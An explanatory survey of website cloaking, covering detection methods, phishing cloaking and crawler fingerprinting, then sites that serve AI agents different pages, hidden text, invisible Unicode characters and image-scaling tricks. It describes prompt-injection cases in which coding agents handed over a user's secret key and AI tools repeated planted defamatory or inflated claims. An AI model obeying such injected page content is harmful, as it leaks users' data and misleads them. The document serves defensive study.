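The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the second has far more non-cloaking pages for it to flag by mistake, so it raises about eleven false alarms for each cloaking page it catches. If p is the share of pages that cloak, the share of flags that are correct is 0.82p / (0.82p + 0.009(1 − p)).

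If one page in a thousand cloaks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the flags to be right, assuming the detector still caught 82% of cloaking pages. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cloaking, and Invernizzi and colleagues found no obvious best trade-off between the two. The method without labelled examples does much worse. About 45% of its flags would be right among the high-risk results, and fewer than 1% would be right if one page in a thousand cloaks.

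The calculation assumes that both error rates are the same across the web, which is doubtful. Hotel pages with live prices probably change more between visits than the average popular page, so their false-positive rate could well be higher. The 11.7% is also an estimate, since it came from the same imperfect classifier.

A search company can tolerate the results in the second column. Its reviewers can check the 981 flagged pages instead of all 100,000, and they will find 82 cloakers. Mara's assistant would have to interrupt her about each flagged page, and eleven times out of twelve the page would not be cloaked.

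### Using real visitors as the second view

Invernizzi and colleagues expected that it would become harder for crawlers to imitate real users. For instance, a cloaker might show its scam only to customers of a particular phone company, although it would then reach fewer people. The researchers therefore proposed comparing the crawler's view of a page with the view from real users' browsers, since a cloaker can't deceive users without showing them the scam.

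They outlined two versions. In one, the search engine adds a short summary of what its crawler saw to each link in the results. When a user clicks, her browser compares the page with the summary and warns her if they differ greatly. In the other, the browser anonymously sends a summary of the page to the search engine, which compares it with its own copy and removes the page from its results if the mismatch persists.

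In the first version, the comparison can stay on the user's machine, but a stale summary causes false alarms, for example when a news site has changed its front page since the crawler's visit. The search engine could allow larger differences for news sites, but that would make cloaking on them harder to detect. The second version handles staleness better, because the engine can fetch the page again before acting. But users may click through to pages where they are signed in, so the summary must not reveal anything personal. Dishonest users could also send false summaries to get a competitor removed. The researchers suggested majority voting as a defence, which would work less well for pages with few visitors.

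The basic idea had already appeared in a patent application by Marc Najork, published in 2003, which proposed a browser toolbar that sent the search engine a signature of each page the user saw. According to *Cloaker Catcher*, that design used cryptographic hashes. These change completely if a single character changes, so a rotating headline would look just like cloaking.

*Cloaker Catcher*, by three researchers at Georgia Tech, replaced these with simhashes, which change only slightly when a page changes slightly. Its Chrome extension checked pages that users reached from Google's search results or ads. A server posed as a crawler and fetched each page five times, an hour apart. It could route the requests through Google Translate so that they came from Google's IP addresses. The server used these copies to build a compact model of how the page normally varied, with separate signatures for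 its text and code structure. The extension downloaded the model and compared it with the page on the user's screen.

The rule flags a page when d − R − μ > Tσ. Here d is the distance between the user's copy and the centre of a group of crawler copies, μ and σ are the average and spread of the distances within that group, and T sets how unusual a copy must be. R allows for steady, innocent differences, such as a site leaving out advertisements for crawlers. The researchers set R at 15 bits for text. Even if all the crawler copies were identical, the text signature of the user's copy could differ from theirs by 15 of its 64 bits without being flagged, so a false price could easily go undetected.

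The system caught 97.1% of cloaking pages, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The false-positive rate would be lower on the web at large, because the test set contained no pages that were identical for both visitors. Automated browsers stood in for users in the test, and the extension's trial with people amounted to favourable comments from several of them. The figures therefore measure how well the comparison works, not how the extension would perform on thousands of people's computers.

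The calculation took roughly a tenth of a second, not counting the time to download the model. Many pages had no model yet. If nobody had asked about a page before, the server returned no answer and only then began its five hourly fetches, so the first visitor had no protection. The extension also trusted any site the user had visited before, on the assumption that scammers target people on their first visit. This reduced false alarms from personalised pages, but a site could escape detection if it started cloaking after the first visit.

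The user's machine sent out the page's address but not its contents. The researchers described how to hide the address among a batch of others but did not build this into the prototype. They also conceded that a small server could not keep up with fetching pages on demand as the number of users grew, and suggested that search engines run the service.

The base rate of cloaking also varied widely in their measurements. After checking the flags by hand, they found cloaking on about 2% of results for searches prone to abuse, 0.36% of results for popular searches, and 0.07% of advertisements for popular searches (17 of 25,209 pages). At the rate for advertisements, a detector that performed as well as *Cloaker Catcher* did in its tests would be right about fewer than one in five of the pages it flagged.

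A search engine could get the user's copy of a page with little extra work, because the user was opening the page anyway. Mara's assistant has no such copy, because she asked it to book the room so that she would not have to open the page.

### Following the checks into the browser

Phishing pages imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords, and their makers need to keep security companies' crawlers away. Many criminals use phishing kits, ready-made websites that they only have to upload. In *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, Oest and colleagues (2018) studied the server-side filters that kits from 2016 to mid-2017 used to turn away unwanted visitors. By the following year, many phishing sites were also using scripts in the visitor's browser to decide whom to turn away.

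A cloaking script can wait for a mouse movement or a click before showing the hidden page, which a server cannot do from the first request alone. But the script has to be sent to the visitor's browser, so an investigator can get a copy of it. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) used such copies to find the hidden pages without passing the scripts' tests.

A script can be written to show a login form only if the mouse moves. An ordinary crawler never moves a mouse, so it gets a blank page. Zhang and colleagues used a modified browser that ran both branches of every such instruction, whether or not the condition was true. This technique, called forced execution, also works when a page has several tests in a row. The program took a screenshot after each path through the script, 46 per site on average. If a screenshot clearly differed from what a normal browser displayed, the script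 was hiding something.

The researchers collected 112,005 phishing sites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019 and found cloaking scripts on 35,067 of them (31.3%). The share rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. In a hand-labelled sample of 4,000 phishing sites, the system missed 1.75% of the cloaked sites and wrongly flagged 1.45% of the others. Most misses came from scripts that ran longer than the 195 seconds allowed for each path. The analysis took about 30 seconds per site on average.

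Scripts that required some action from the visitor became the most common kind, rising from 40% of cloaked sites in 2018 to 61% in 2019. Some made the visitor close a pop-up or solve a fake "I am not a robot" test. Other scripts delayed the page, or showed it only to a random share of visitors, since a crawler that was not shown it might not come back.

To test whether cloaking worked, Zhang and colleagues set up 150 imitation PayPal phishing sites and reported them to Google, PayPal and other organisations that fight phishing. Fifty waited for a mouse movement, 50 had a fake robot test, and 50 asked for permission to send notifications. After seven days, Microsoft Edge was the only major browser they monitored that had blocked any of the sites. The 21 sites it blocked all had the fake robot test, and it blocked them because their scrambled code resembled malware, not because Microsoft's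 crawler had passed the test.

They then tested how many people each trick would keep out by showing 879 paid volunteers harmless pages that hid the words "Hello World". Everyone saw the words on the page that waited for a mouse movement, and 98% got past the fake robot test. Only 43% saw them when they first had to allow notifications, mostly because the others refused. The first two tricks therefore kept out crawlers but almost no people.

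Forced execution needs only one copy of the page, which makes it useful for an agent that has no second view. It fails if the script sends its findings to the server, which then decides what to deliver, because the hidden page isn't in the script. Zhang and colleagues found no phishing sites in their data that combined the two methods this way. They noted that a determined attacker could also defeat the analysis by placing long loops before the hidden part.

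The low error rates may not carry over to ordinary websites either. Every site in the sample was a phishing site. On a legitimate hotel page, many scripts change the display when a visitor opens a menu or picks a date. Running every branch of those scripts would produce dozens of screenshots with harmless differences, and might also trigger the booking button.

Kits make phishing sites easy to copy, but the shared code also helps defenders. Zhang and colleagues traced the scripts to 1,128 groups of related code, and the largest fifth of the groups accounted for about three-quarters of the sites. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) automatically sorted pages by the kit behind them, with 97% accuracy on labelled examples. An analyst who has worked out how one kit hides its pages may therefore not need to start again with each new site that uses it.

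### Learning the crawlers' fingerprints in advance

A cloaker can also prepare before any crawler arrives. *PhishPrint* (Acharya and Vadrevu, 2021) showed that this takes few resources. It profiled 23 security crawlers, including those behind Google Safe Browsing, whose warnings appear in Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

The researchers registered one domain name, created thousands of unique web addresses under it, and put a harmless page at each. They then reported each address to a single security company as suspected phishing. Nobody else knew the address, so any visitor was almost certainly a crawler run by that company or by another company it shared reports with. The page recorded the visitor's IP address and request headers. It also recorded the installed fonts and how the browser drew two hidden images, details that vary with a computer's software and graphics hardware.

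Over 70 days, 18,532 reported web addresses drew visits from 15,394 network addresses, but the visiting browsers had only 204 distinct combinations of fonts and drawings. Google Safe Browsing used 619 network addresses in 83 countries, but its browsers had just two such combinations. The companies had spent money on varied network locations but ran nearly identical browsers from them. Several crawlers produced no combination because their browsers could not run the code that collects it.

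Acharya and Vadrevu then built 20 imitation phishing pages that used these weaknesses to recognise crawlers, and six that did not. They reported all 26 to every crawler daily for two weeks. Chrome blocked the six unprotected pages in about three hours, and the other browsers blocked them within about ten and a half hours. Eighteen of the 20 protected pages were still working after a month of monitoring. People, rather than crawlers, probably caught the other two. Users of the reporting site PhishTank had identified one by hand, and a domain registrar had taken down the other after an abuse complaint.

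When 1,150 volunteers visited a harmless page with the same filters, the filters mistook 21% of them for crawlers, mostly because their browsers shared a fingerprint with a crawler. A phisher would have lost those victims. Collecting the details also took about four seconds on average, though a phisher could pass this off as a slow page. Evading only Google Safe Browsing would lose far fewer victims. In a separate database of about 467,000 web users, only 0.07% had a browser that drew the test image in the same way as one of its crawlers.

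If a hotel that cloaks against agents mistook a person for an agent, it would not lose a sale, but she would see the €180 price and might notice and complain. The hotel would therefore want a narrow filter that seldom catches people, even if it missed some agents. A narrow filter could be enough to catch an agent that runs many copies of the same browser in a data centre.

Acharya and Vadrevu recommended that crawlers use full browsers and connect through home networks. Full browsers handle fewer pages per machine than simple download programs, and some companies replied that they might not be able to afford more varied networks. Installing different sets of fonts is easier. The researchers also suggested adding a little random noise to the drawings used for fingerprinting on each visit, as the Brave browser does, so that a list of past fingerprints soon becomes useless. Blocking the fingerprinting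 code would not help, because a site can treat a missing fingerprint as a sign of a crawler.

### Choosing a disguise for each site

A site can block a crawler because of its location, even if its browser looks like a real person's. For example, a phishing page aimed at customers of a Japanese bank may block everyone outside Japan, including people on ordinary home connections. A crawler could try every combination of country, network and device, but the number of visits would grow quickly.

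Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, used a language model to choose the combination instead. The system first visits the suspect address with a simple browser and records the response, even if it is only an error message. It adds details about the domain's registration and security certificate, then searches a database for similar cases. The model receives up to ten of these, five in which a crawler reached the phishing page and five in which it did not. It recommends a set of request headers, a country and a type of network, and gives its reasons. The system then revisits the page with these settings and passes the result to an ordinary phishing detector.

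The method relies on criminals reusing their tools. Nakano and colleagues cite a study of 2,933 phishing kits in which 97% contained cloaking, most often a check of the User-Agent string or network address. If two sites use the same kit, a disguise that got past the checks on one has a good chance of working on the other.

They tested the system on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days. With the best of three language models, it was 88.0% accurate and took 16.69 seconds per address. It improved phishing detection by up to 33.8%, depending on the detector, over a standard setup that ran Chrome without a visible window on a cloud machine in the United States. The model recommended 91 different profiles. Invernizzi and colleagues needed 33 visits to cover 11 profiles, while this system needs two. However, it makes no repeat visits to measure churn and depends on a separate detector to judge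 the page.

Its savings depend on the database already containing similar labelled cases, so a new kit with unfamiliar conditions may have no useful match. The preliminary visit is also a risk because it uses an undisguised crawler. A site that recognised the crawler could start showing everyone the harmless page for a while, and the disguised visit a few seconds later would get only that page.

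## Websites that recognise AI agents and answer them differently, 2025 and 2026

A site can give AI agents a different page only if it recognises them. Early in 2026 Fayolle and colleagues tested how hard they are to recognise. They set up one unprotected website and nine with common defences against bots, including a filter on the User-Agent string, two CAPTCHAs, a puzzle that takes computing time to solve, and Cloudflare's free tools. Each site showed a large clock and a short form. The page generated a new code for every visit, and a visit succeeded only if the visitor sent that code back with the form, which proved that it had read the live page and not a stored copy.

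Between 28 January and 24 February the team made 1,449 visits with six AI agents, six older tools and ordinary browsers. Their classifiers could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another. The first two signals a server receives, the network address and the encryption message, were weak separately, but using both, the classifiers labelled 81% of visits correctly. They identified every cloud agent from these two signals, and the errors were among tools on the researchers' own machines, which shared a network with the human visitors.

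A site can identify a cloud agent before sending any of the page. For an agent that runs in the user's own browser, the site also needs the browser's characteristics. A script has to collect most of these, so the site would probably send the agent-specific content in a later response.

Several agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them look more like people, but it often made them look less like people. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed the User-Agent string and invented referrers, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely show. BrowserUse's cloud agent normally connects through home internet connections, but in stealth mode it connected from data centres, and 98% of its IP addresses had a bad reputation, compared with 2% in normal mode. Google's CAPTCHA let both tools through in normal mode and blocked both in stealth mode. Stealth mode sometimes helped, as when Crawl4AI used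 it to get past Cloudflare's bot blocking, which had stopped it in normal mode.

The agents that changed the browser least were best at getting past the defences. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude for Chrome used ordinary Chrome on the user's machine and, running Sonnet 4.5, both got through all nine sets of defences. The classifiers still recognised them. This would suit a site that wants to cloak, because the agent gets in and finishes its task with no sign that the site identified it.

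Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with other signals. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also attributes visits to particular agents, using timing and behaviour as well as network signals. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a test site that gave each agent and each human participant a private copy at a random address, to keep stray visitors out of the records. Websites do not always recognise agents, however. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues built an experimental agent that got past the bot defences in 89% of the tasks in a standard test.

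### Harmful pages that only an agent receives

In August 2025 Zychlinski described how an attacker could use this. The attacker controls a web server and knows roughly what agents' traffic looks like. They want to make an agent do something its user has not authorised, such as handing over private data, without the user or a security scanner noticing.

The server sends its ordinary page to people, to known crawlers such as Google's, and to any visitor it can't identify. It sends the harmful page only when the fingerprint strongly suggests an agent. The harmful page may also include an instruction to finish the original task, so that the user gets a sensible answer and has no reason to investigate.

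Zychlinski tried this on a small internal website with documentation for programmers. The site showed people the documentation, but it showed agents a demand to authenticate first with a secret key stored on the user's machine. He tested Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor, a programming tool. All three complied, although he had made the request look more suspicious than necessary.

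He does not report how many times he ran the test. The models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may refuse such a request. He also used his own site, so the test showed that agents would obey the page but showed little about how reliably someone else's server would recognise them.

Two months later, SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) described two tests of commercial AI tools, including ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. SPLX sells security testing for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its tests were simple enough for others to repeat.

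SPLX invented a designer, Zerphina Quortane, and gave her a website. Ordinary browsers received a pleasant portfolio. When the User-Agent string named an AI tool, the server instead sent a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed failed projects and ethical violations. ChatGPT Atlas and other AI tools repeated these claims. SPLX found that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity checked the source or flagged the inconsistency, but they received only the damaging profile and would have needed a second copy of the page to see that the two differed.

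The second test used five invented candidates for a job. Four had the same résumé for every visitor. The fifth, Natalie Carter, had a modest résumé for people and one with grander titles and more leadership experience for AI tools. SPLX asked Atlas to score the candidates from their web pages, then had the same model score downloaded copies of the résumés that people saw:

| Candidate | Score from the pages served to Atlas | Score from the copies people see |
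|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

The second run used local files as well as different text for Carter. The other four scores were identical in both runs, so the switch to local files probably made no difference. A recruiter who opened Carter's page would find the weakest résumé of the five at the top of the list and, like Mara, would probably blame the assistant.

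A more cautious model might help with Zychlinski's page, since a request for a secret key is odd in itself. It would help less with Carter's résumé, which contains no instruction to the model and nothing implausible.

These demonstrations show that one rule on a server can change what an AI tool reports, and that the tools tested did not check for this. They don't show how often it happens, since the testers owned every site. SPLX's subjects were also fictional, so probably nothing elsewhere on the web contradicted the false pages. A lie about a well-known person or company would compete with other sources. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for text that popular websites send only to agents and found that it was rare.

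### Cloaking in a catalogue of attacks

In March 2026 five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to classify web content that manipulates agents. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts the attacks by target: an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the behaviour of many agents together, or the person who supervises the agent. "Dynamic cloaking" is one of four attacks on perception. The other three hide instructions in a page's code, in media files such as images, or behind formatting.

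Cloaking does not fit neatly into a single class, because it is a way of delivering content and the content can be anything. Franklin and colleagues accept that the classes overlap. Zychlinski's page was designed to extract data, which falls under attacks on the agent's actions. Carter's résumé used flattering wording to sway a judgement, which falls under attacks on reasoning. A filter that looks for hidden commands therefore covers only some of what a cloaking site can send.

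The Decoder quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. However, the paper's main evidence for cloaking aimed at agents is Zychlinski's demonstration, and the paper describes the attacks on groups of agents and on supervisors as more theoretical. Its classification is a useful list of possible attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

Franklin and colleagues also warn that if rules required agents to disclose their identity, attackers could use the disclosure to target them. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that agents carry an identity that sites can verify, because many sites refuse an agent whose claim they can't check. Both points seem right, since the hotel could use the same signature that gets Mara's assistant into the Harbour Hotel's website to single it out and show it the €180 page. An agent could keep the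 benefits of identifying itself and reduce the risk if something else also fetched the page without that identity.

### Advertisements for machines at TIME

The clearest real case so far is TIME magazine's placement of labelled advertisements in the copies of its web pages that it serves to AI agents. In June 2026 TIME began converting its pages to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. A Markdown copy takes AI systems less processing to read because it leaves out the design and images. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that some of these copies contained advertisements by the end of July. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body.

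Digiday did not explain how the system worked, so two developers investigated. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) repeatedly requested a health article from one machine, changing only the User-Agent string. He received an ordinary web page of about 303,000 bytes when the string was for Chrome, Safari or Googlebot, but 13,409 bytes of Markdown when it was for the crawlers of Anthropic and Perplexity or the one that feeds ChatGPT's search.

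That article had no advertisement. When he requested TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 as Anthropic's crawler, the copy included a set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, such as which banks offer early direct deposit. A line at the top labelled it as sponsored content. The page people saw did not mention the bank. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, The Register repeated the test and got the same result.

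Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found advertisements between the headline and the article on about a quarter of the pages he fetched. On those pages, the advertisement made up 41 to 70% of the text the crawler received. Time also served the advertisements to programs that fetch a page when a user asks an assistant to read it, so they could reach agents in the middle of a task as well as crawlers building an index.

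TIME's executives gave Digiday two main reasons. The first was that pages AI systems can easily read should appear more often in AI-generated answers, which matters to a publisher as search engines send it fewer readers. The second was that TIME gets more visits from bots than from people on most days, and advertising to bots could earn money from that traffic. Digiday reported in another article that Markdown cut the number of tokens, the units of text that models process, by about 90% on average. The Economist was testing agent-readable copies only of marketing material that was already outside its paywall.

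The advertisers want to influence what AI systems tell people. Jonah Goodhart, who runs Mobian, told Digiday that an advertisement shown to a person influences only that person, while influencing ChatGPT could change what it tells everyone. Mobian, which makes the Markdown pages and the advertisements, asks AI search engines the questions from each advertisement to see whether the brand becomes more visible. Digiday gave no results and reported that it was unclear whether language models treat such advertisements differently from articles.

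TIME's best defence is that it labelled the advertising, which no rule required. Lane credits TIME for this but doubts that the label will stay with the advertisement's text. Many AI systems split a long page into short passages and retrieve only those that seem relevant. One advertisement was 20 kilobytes long and labelled only at the top, so a passage from the middle could carry the advertiser's claims under TIME's name with no sign that anyone had paid for them. MarTech raises a similar concern that the person reading the AI's answer may not learn that advertising shaped it.

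Suppose Mara asks her assistant which bank to use, and it recommends Ally and cites TIME. If she opens the page to check, she finds a list of inventions that mentions no bank. The advertisement may be accurate, but she cannot tell that it influenced the recommendation.

This is agent-targeted cloaking by the definition used here. It probably does not break Google's rule against cloaking, because Google's search crawler gets the same page as people. Lane suspects that TIME did this because Google has long punished sites that show its crawler something else. AI companies have no equivalent rule that publishers can expect them to enforce. Rob Derow of the Boston Consulting Group told Digiday that the biggest risk for publishers was that AI companies might later treat the practice as cloaking and penalise it. Green (2026), in *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We’re Building For AI*, asks whether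 the industry is forgetting what it learned from search engines.

The practice was still going in October, when Chen and colleagues found sponsored agent pages at the same publisher.

### A wrong answer from the wrong tool

Lane's first results were partly wrong, for a reason that affects any comparison fetch. He used curl, a simple download program, and changed its User-Agent string to the names of various bots. TIME's server refused him when he posed as GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. He concluded that TIME was blocking both crawlers that collect training data and programs that fetch pages for users, and was making money only from crawlers that serve AI search.

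When he sent the same names from a program written in Python, all three received the Markdown pages and the advertisements. He ruled out differences in the request headers, so the encryption message was the likely cause. The server seems to have refused visitors that claimed to be a known bot but sent an encryption message that looked like curl's. Schmalbach, who published two days later, also reported that TIME blocked GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and his result may well have the same cause.

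Some of the refusals were real. Lane found that TIME turned away the crawlers of Meta and Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes large copies of the web, and Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported that TIME admits only approved bots. But TIME's servers did not always follow its published file of instructions for AI systems, which allowed only four AI companies. Anthropic was not one of them, yet its crawlers received the pages and the advertisements.

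Lane now recommends repeating every test with a second, unrelated program. If the results differ, the tester's tools may be the cause. An agent that changes only its name for a comparison fetch could likewise raise a false alarm, because the site may be reacting to the mismatch between that name and the rest of the agent's fingerprint.

A detector could also easily tell that TIME's two copies of a page differ, since their format and size are so different. Deciding which differences matter is harder. On about three-quarters of the pages Lane fetched, the Markdown copy had no advertisement. A detector that compared the raw files would flag all of these pages anyway, while one that first extracted the text from both copies would be more likely to flag only the advertisements.

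### Decoys for unwanted bots

Some site owners mislead bots to protect themselves. AI companies' crawlers can copy a site's content without permission and add to its hosting costs, and some ignore requests to stay away. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that if a site simply refuses a crawler, the operator learns that the crawler has been recognised and changes tactics.

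AI Labyrinth, a free Cloudflare tool that website owners can switch on, gives crawlers no obvious sign that they have been detected. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is collecting pages without permission, it adds links to the page that are invisible to people. A crawler that follows them wastes time and computing power on a network of AI-generated pages unrelated to the site. Because a person is very unlikely to go four links deep, a visitor that does so is likely a bot, and Cloudflare uses these visits to improve its bot detection.

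Ordinary visitors and verified crawlers do not receive the links. Cloudflare bases the decoy pages on real science to avoid spreading false information. A legitimate assistant that followed the links by mistake would waste time and might be added to a list of bad bots, but it should not pick up false information.

Other defences target agents that break into computer systems. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes ways to protect networks from these agents by exploiting the weaknesses of language models. The defender places text in the network's own files and services to steer the attacking agent away from valuable systems, bait it into exposing itself, or trap it in loops. Unlike AI Labyrinth, this does not seem to depend on recognising the visitor first, because the same text can be left in place for everyone and only an AI attacker is likely to react to it.

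The white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. The study found that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people.

WebCloak, which Xinfeng Li and colleagues published in 2026, protects web pages from agents that copy their content. According to Nilforushan and colleagues, it keeps changing the page's structure and adds what they call semantic labyrinths to make it hard for a language model to extract the real content.

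An agent may struggle to tell these defences from attacks. The Harbour Hotel might feed suspected bots a false price of €180 because it believes a competitor is using bots to copy its prices. If its software mistakes Mara's assistant for one of them, she pays €30 too much, although the hotel never meant to deceive a guest. Fayolle and colleagues point out that current defences make little allowance for agents on legitimate errands, such as booking a train ticket. As more sites adopt decoys, comparison fetches will reveal more differences not caused by fraud, and some of these will still harm the user.

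### Who gets the harmful copy

Cloaking for agents uses much the same methods of recognition as earlier cloaking, but it sends the harmful page to a different visitor:

| Kind of cloaking | What the automated visitor gets | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search spam | A page full of keywords | The scam |
| Phishing | A harmless page or an error | The fake login form |
| Agent-targeted attack | The harmful page | The ordinary page |

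This makes one part of detection, obtaining the harmful page, much easier than it was for phishing investigators, who needed elaborate disguises. An agent receives the page without a disguise, and its developer can save an exact copy.

The agent now needs a copy of the clean page for comparison, which should usually be easier to get than the harmful one. In Zychlinski's model, the server sends the clean page to every visitor it does not recognise as an agent, so a second visitor only has to avoid looking like one. This is still difficult, given how badly the stealth modes performed. If the server recognises the second visitor as an agent too, it sends the harmful page again, and the matching copies wrongly suggest that the page is safe.

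Zychlinski suggests that developers could also catch cloaking sites by sending out decoy agents, which raise an alarm when a website tries to make them use or send data that it should not have. This would work well against pages that request secrets, but it would not catch Carter's résumé or the €180 room, because those pages request nothing unusual.

Other parts of detection get harder because people don't see the harmful page and so can't report it. In Zychlinski's model, known security scanners also get the ordinary page, so they miss the harmful one. A service such as PhishParrot, which chooses a disguise to resemble a phishing victim, would also have to imitate AI agents.

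Outsiders cannot convincingly impersonate some agents, because they cannot forge a signature such as the one OpenAI's cloud browser adds to its requests. A site could show a harmful page only to visitors with that signature. Independent researchers would then see only the ordinary page, whatever agent name they used, and the harmful page could be discovered only by OpenAI or by someone who used its agent and kept a record.

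The comparison also has to finish before the agent acts, since in Zychlinski's test the harm was done once the agent handed over the key. Letting the same model read both copies and decide whether they match is risky, because the harmful copy may contain text that influences the decision. A simple program that compares the two texts before the model sees either would avoid that problem, but it would be worse at judging which differences matter.

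## Text that machines read and people do not see

A site can also mislead an agent without singling it out, by hiding text in the file that everyone receives. The Harbour Hotel could write its €180 price in white letters on a white background, beside the €150 that people see. Mara's assistant might then read both prices and have to choose between them.

Hidden text can contain instructions as well as false prices. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a test in which the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions in white text and code comments on a web page. When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise the page, Comet followed the instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. The trick also works outside websites. Anthropic gives the example of an email with white text instructing an assistant to forward confidential messages.

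### What agents receive instead of a screen

Agents read web pages in several forms, and some use more than one. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions MindAct, which uses filtered source code; AgentOccam, which uses the accessibility tree; and UI-TARS, which uses screenshots. The accessibility tree is an outline of headings, links, buttons and text that the browser builds for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Other agents first convert the page to plain text or Markdown.

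Each form includes different things that a person would miss:

| Hidden item | Source code | Plain text or Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's comment | yes | rarely | no | no |
| Text that the page's styling switches off | yes | usually | no | no |
| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Description of an image | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
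| Invisible characters | yes | usually | usually | no |
| Detail that appears when an image shrinks | no | no | no | yes, if the software shrinks it |

The accessibility tree can also leave out things that people see. A site can tell screen readers to skip part of the page and give them a label to read instead. Some shops do this with prices, because a screen reader may misread a price displayed in large and small digits. The Harbour could use the same feature to show people €150 and give screen readers a label of €180.

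### Invisible characters and shrunken images

Some hidden text sits inside a sentence that people can see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width and a block of "tag" characters that match the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Browsers normally draw nothing for the tag characters. The Harbour could use them to spell out a sentence after the words "Double room". Mara would see only those two words, but a model that receives the text might decode the hidden sentence.

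Attackers also use odd characters to get past filters. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that put zero-width characters between the letters of suspicious words so that a search for those words would fail. The page also replaced some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones and used a character that makes the browser display text backwards.

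Images can hide text because AI software often shrinks large ones before passing them to a model. The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep one pixel from each block and discard the others. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can write a message in those alone, scattered across a dark or busy part of a photograph where people are unlikely to notice them. In the small version, they sit side by side and form readable words. Other methods average neighbouring pixels, but they also follow a known formula, so an attacker can work backwards from the small image they want to a large one that will produce it.

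To check whether an image contains text that appears only when it is shrunk, a developer can shrink it with the same method and settings as the agent and read the result. A message designed for one method may not appear under another.

### Comparing the code with the screen

A rendering comparison has five steps:

1. Open the page in a real browser and let its scripts run. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, waited 30 seconds. Waiting matters because the page that Unit 42 examined decoded one of its hidden instructions only after a delay, when a quick scanner would already have finished.
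2. Collect the visible text. For each piece of text, the program asks the browser for its size, position, colour and transparency, and for whatever lies on top of it. It leaves out text that is tiny, transparent, off the page, covered, or almost the same colour as its background.
3. Collect all the text in the code, including comments, image descriptions and other labels.
4. Subtract the visible text from all the text.
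5. Examine the remainder for sentences that address an AI system or contradict the visible page.

For the Harbour, the first four steps might produce this:

| Text in the code | Visible on screen? |
|---|---|
| Double room €150 | yes |
| Double room €180 | no, white on white |
| Suite €220 | no, behind a closed tab |
| Skip to main content | no, for screen readers |
| View of the harbour from a balcony | no, image description |
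| Price box, version 3 | no, programmer's comment |

Five of the six lines end up in the remainder, but only the €180 line is a trick. Real pages contain far more legitimate hidden text than this example, including closed menus, answers that appear when someone clicks a question, and invisible form fields that hold security codes. A program that flagged every page with a remainder would therefore flag most of the web.

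The fifth step therefore needs a narrower rule. For prices, the program could look for a hidden amount that differs from the visible amount for the same item. It would flag the €180 line but not the suite, because the visible page gives no other price for the suite. It would still wrongly flag a hidden members' rate for the double room, although Mara might want to know about that rate.

The thresholds in the second step also flag text that nobody meant to hide. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many designers use grey text that falls below this minimum but that people can still read.

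Harmless hidden content also makes trained detectors less accurate. For *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University tested more than 20 models on pages with varying amounts of harmless material that resembled an attack, such as comments and hidden form fields. Average accuracy fell from 90.2% with no such material to 81.2% with three pieces, and adding more made little difference.

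The subtraction misses invisible characters because they sit inside text that the browser reports as visible. They need a separate check, which can't reject all of them because Persian and many emoji use zero-width characters legitimately.

A site can also supply its own font, including one that draws an 8 as a 5. The code would then contain €180 and the screen would show €150, but the browser would report the price as ordinary visible text. To catch this, a program has to read the characters from a screenshot and compare them with the code. This would also pick up text that a script draws directly onto the screen, which never appears in the code as page text. However, if character recognition misread a single digit in a price, the error would look like a deliberate trick by the site.

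### What scans of the public web found

Khodayari and colleagues measured how much text on the public web gives instructions to AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions. They found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore grouped similar matches for review and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

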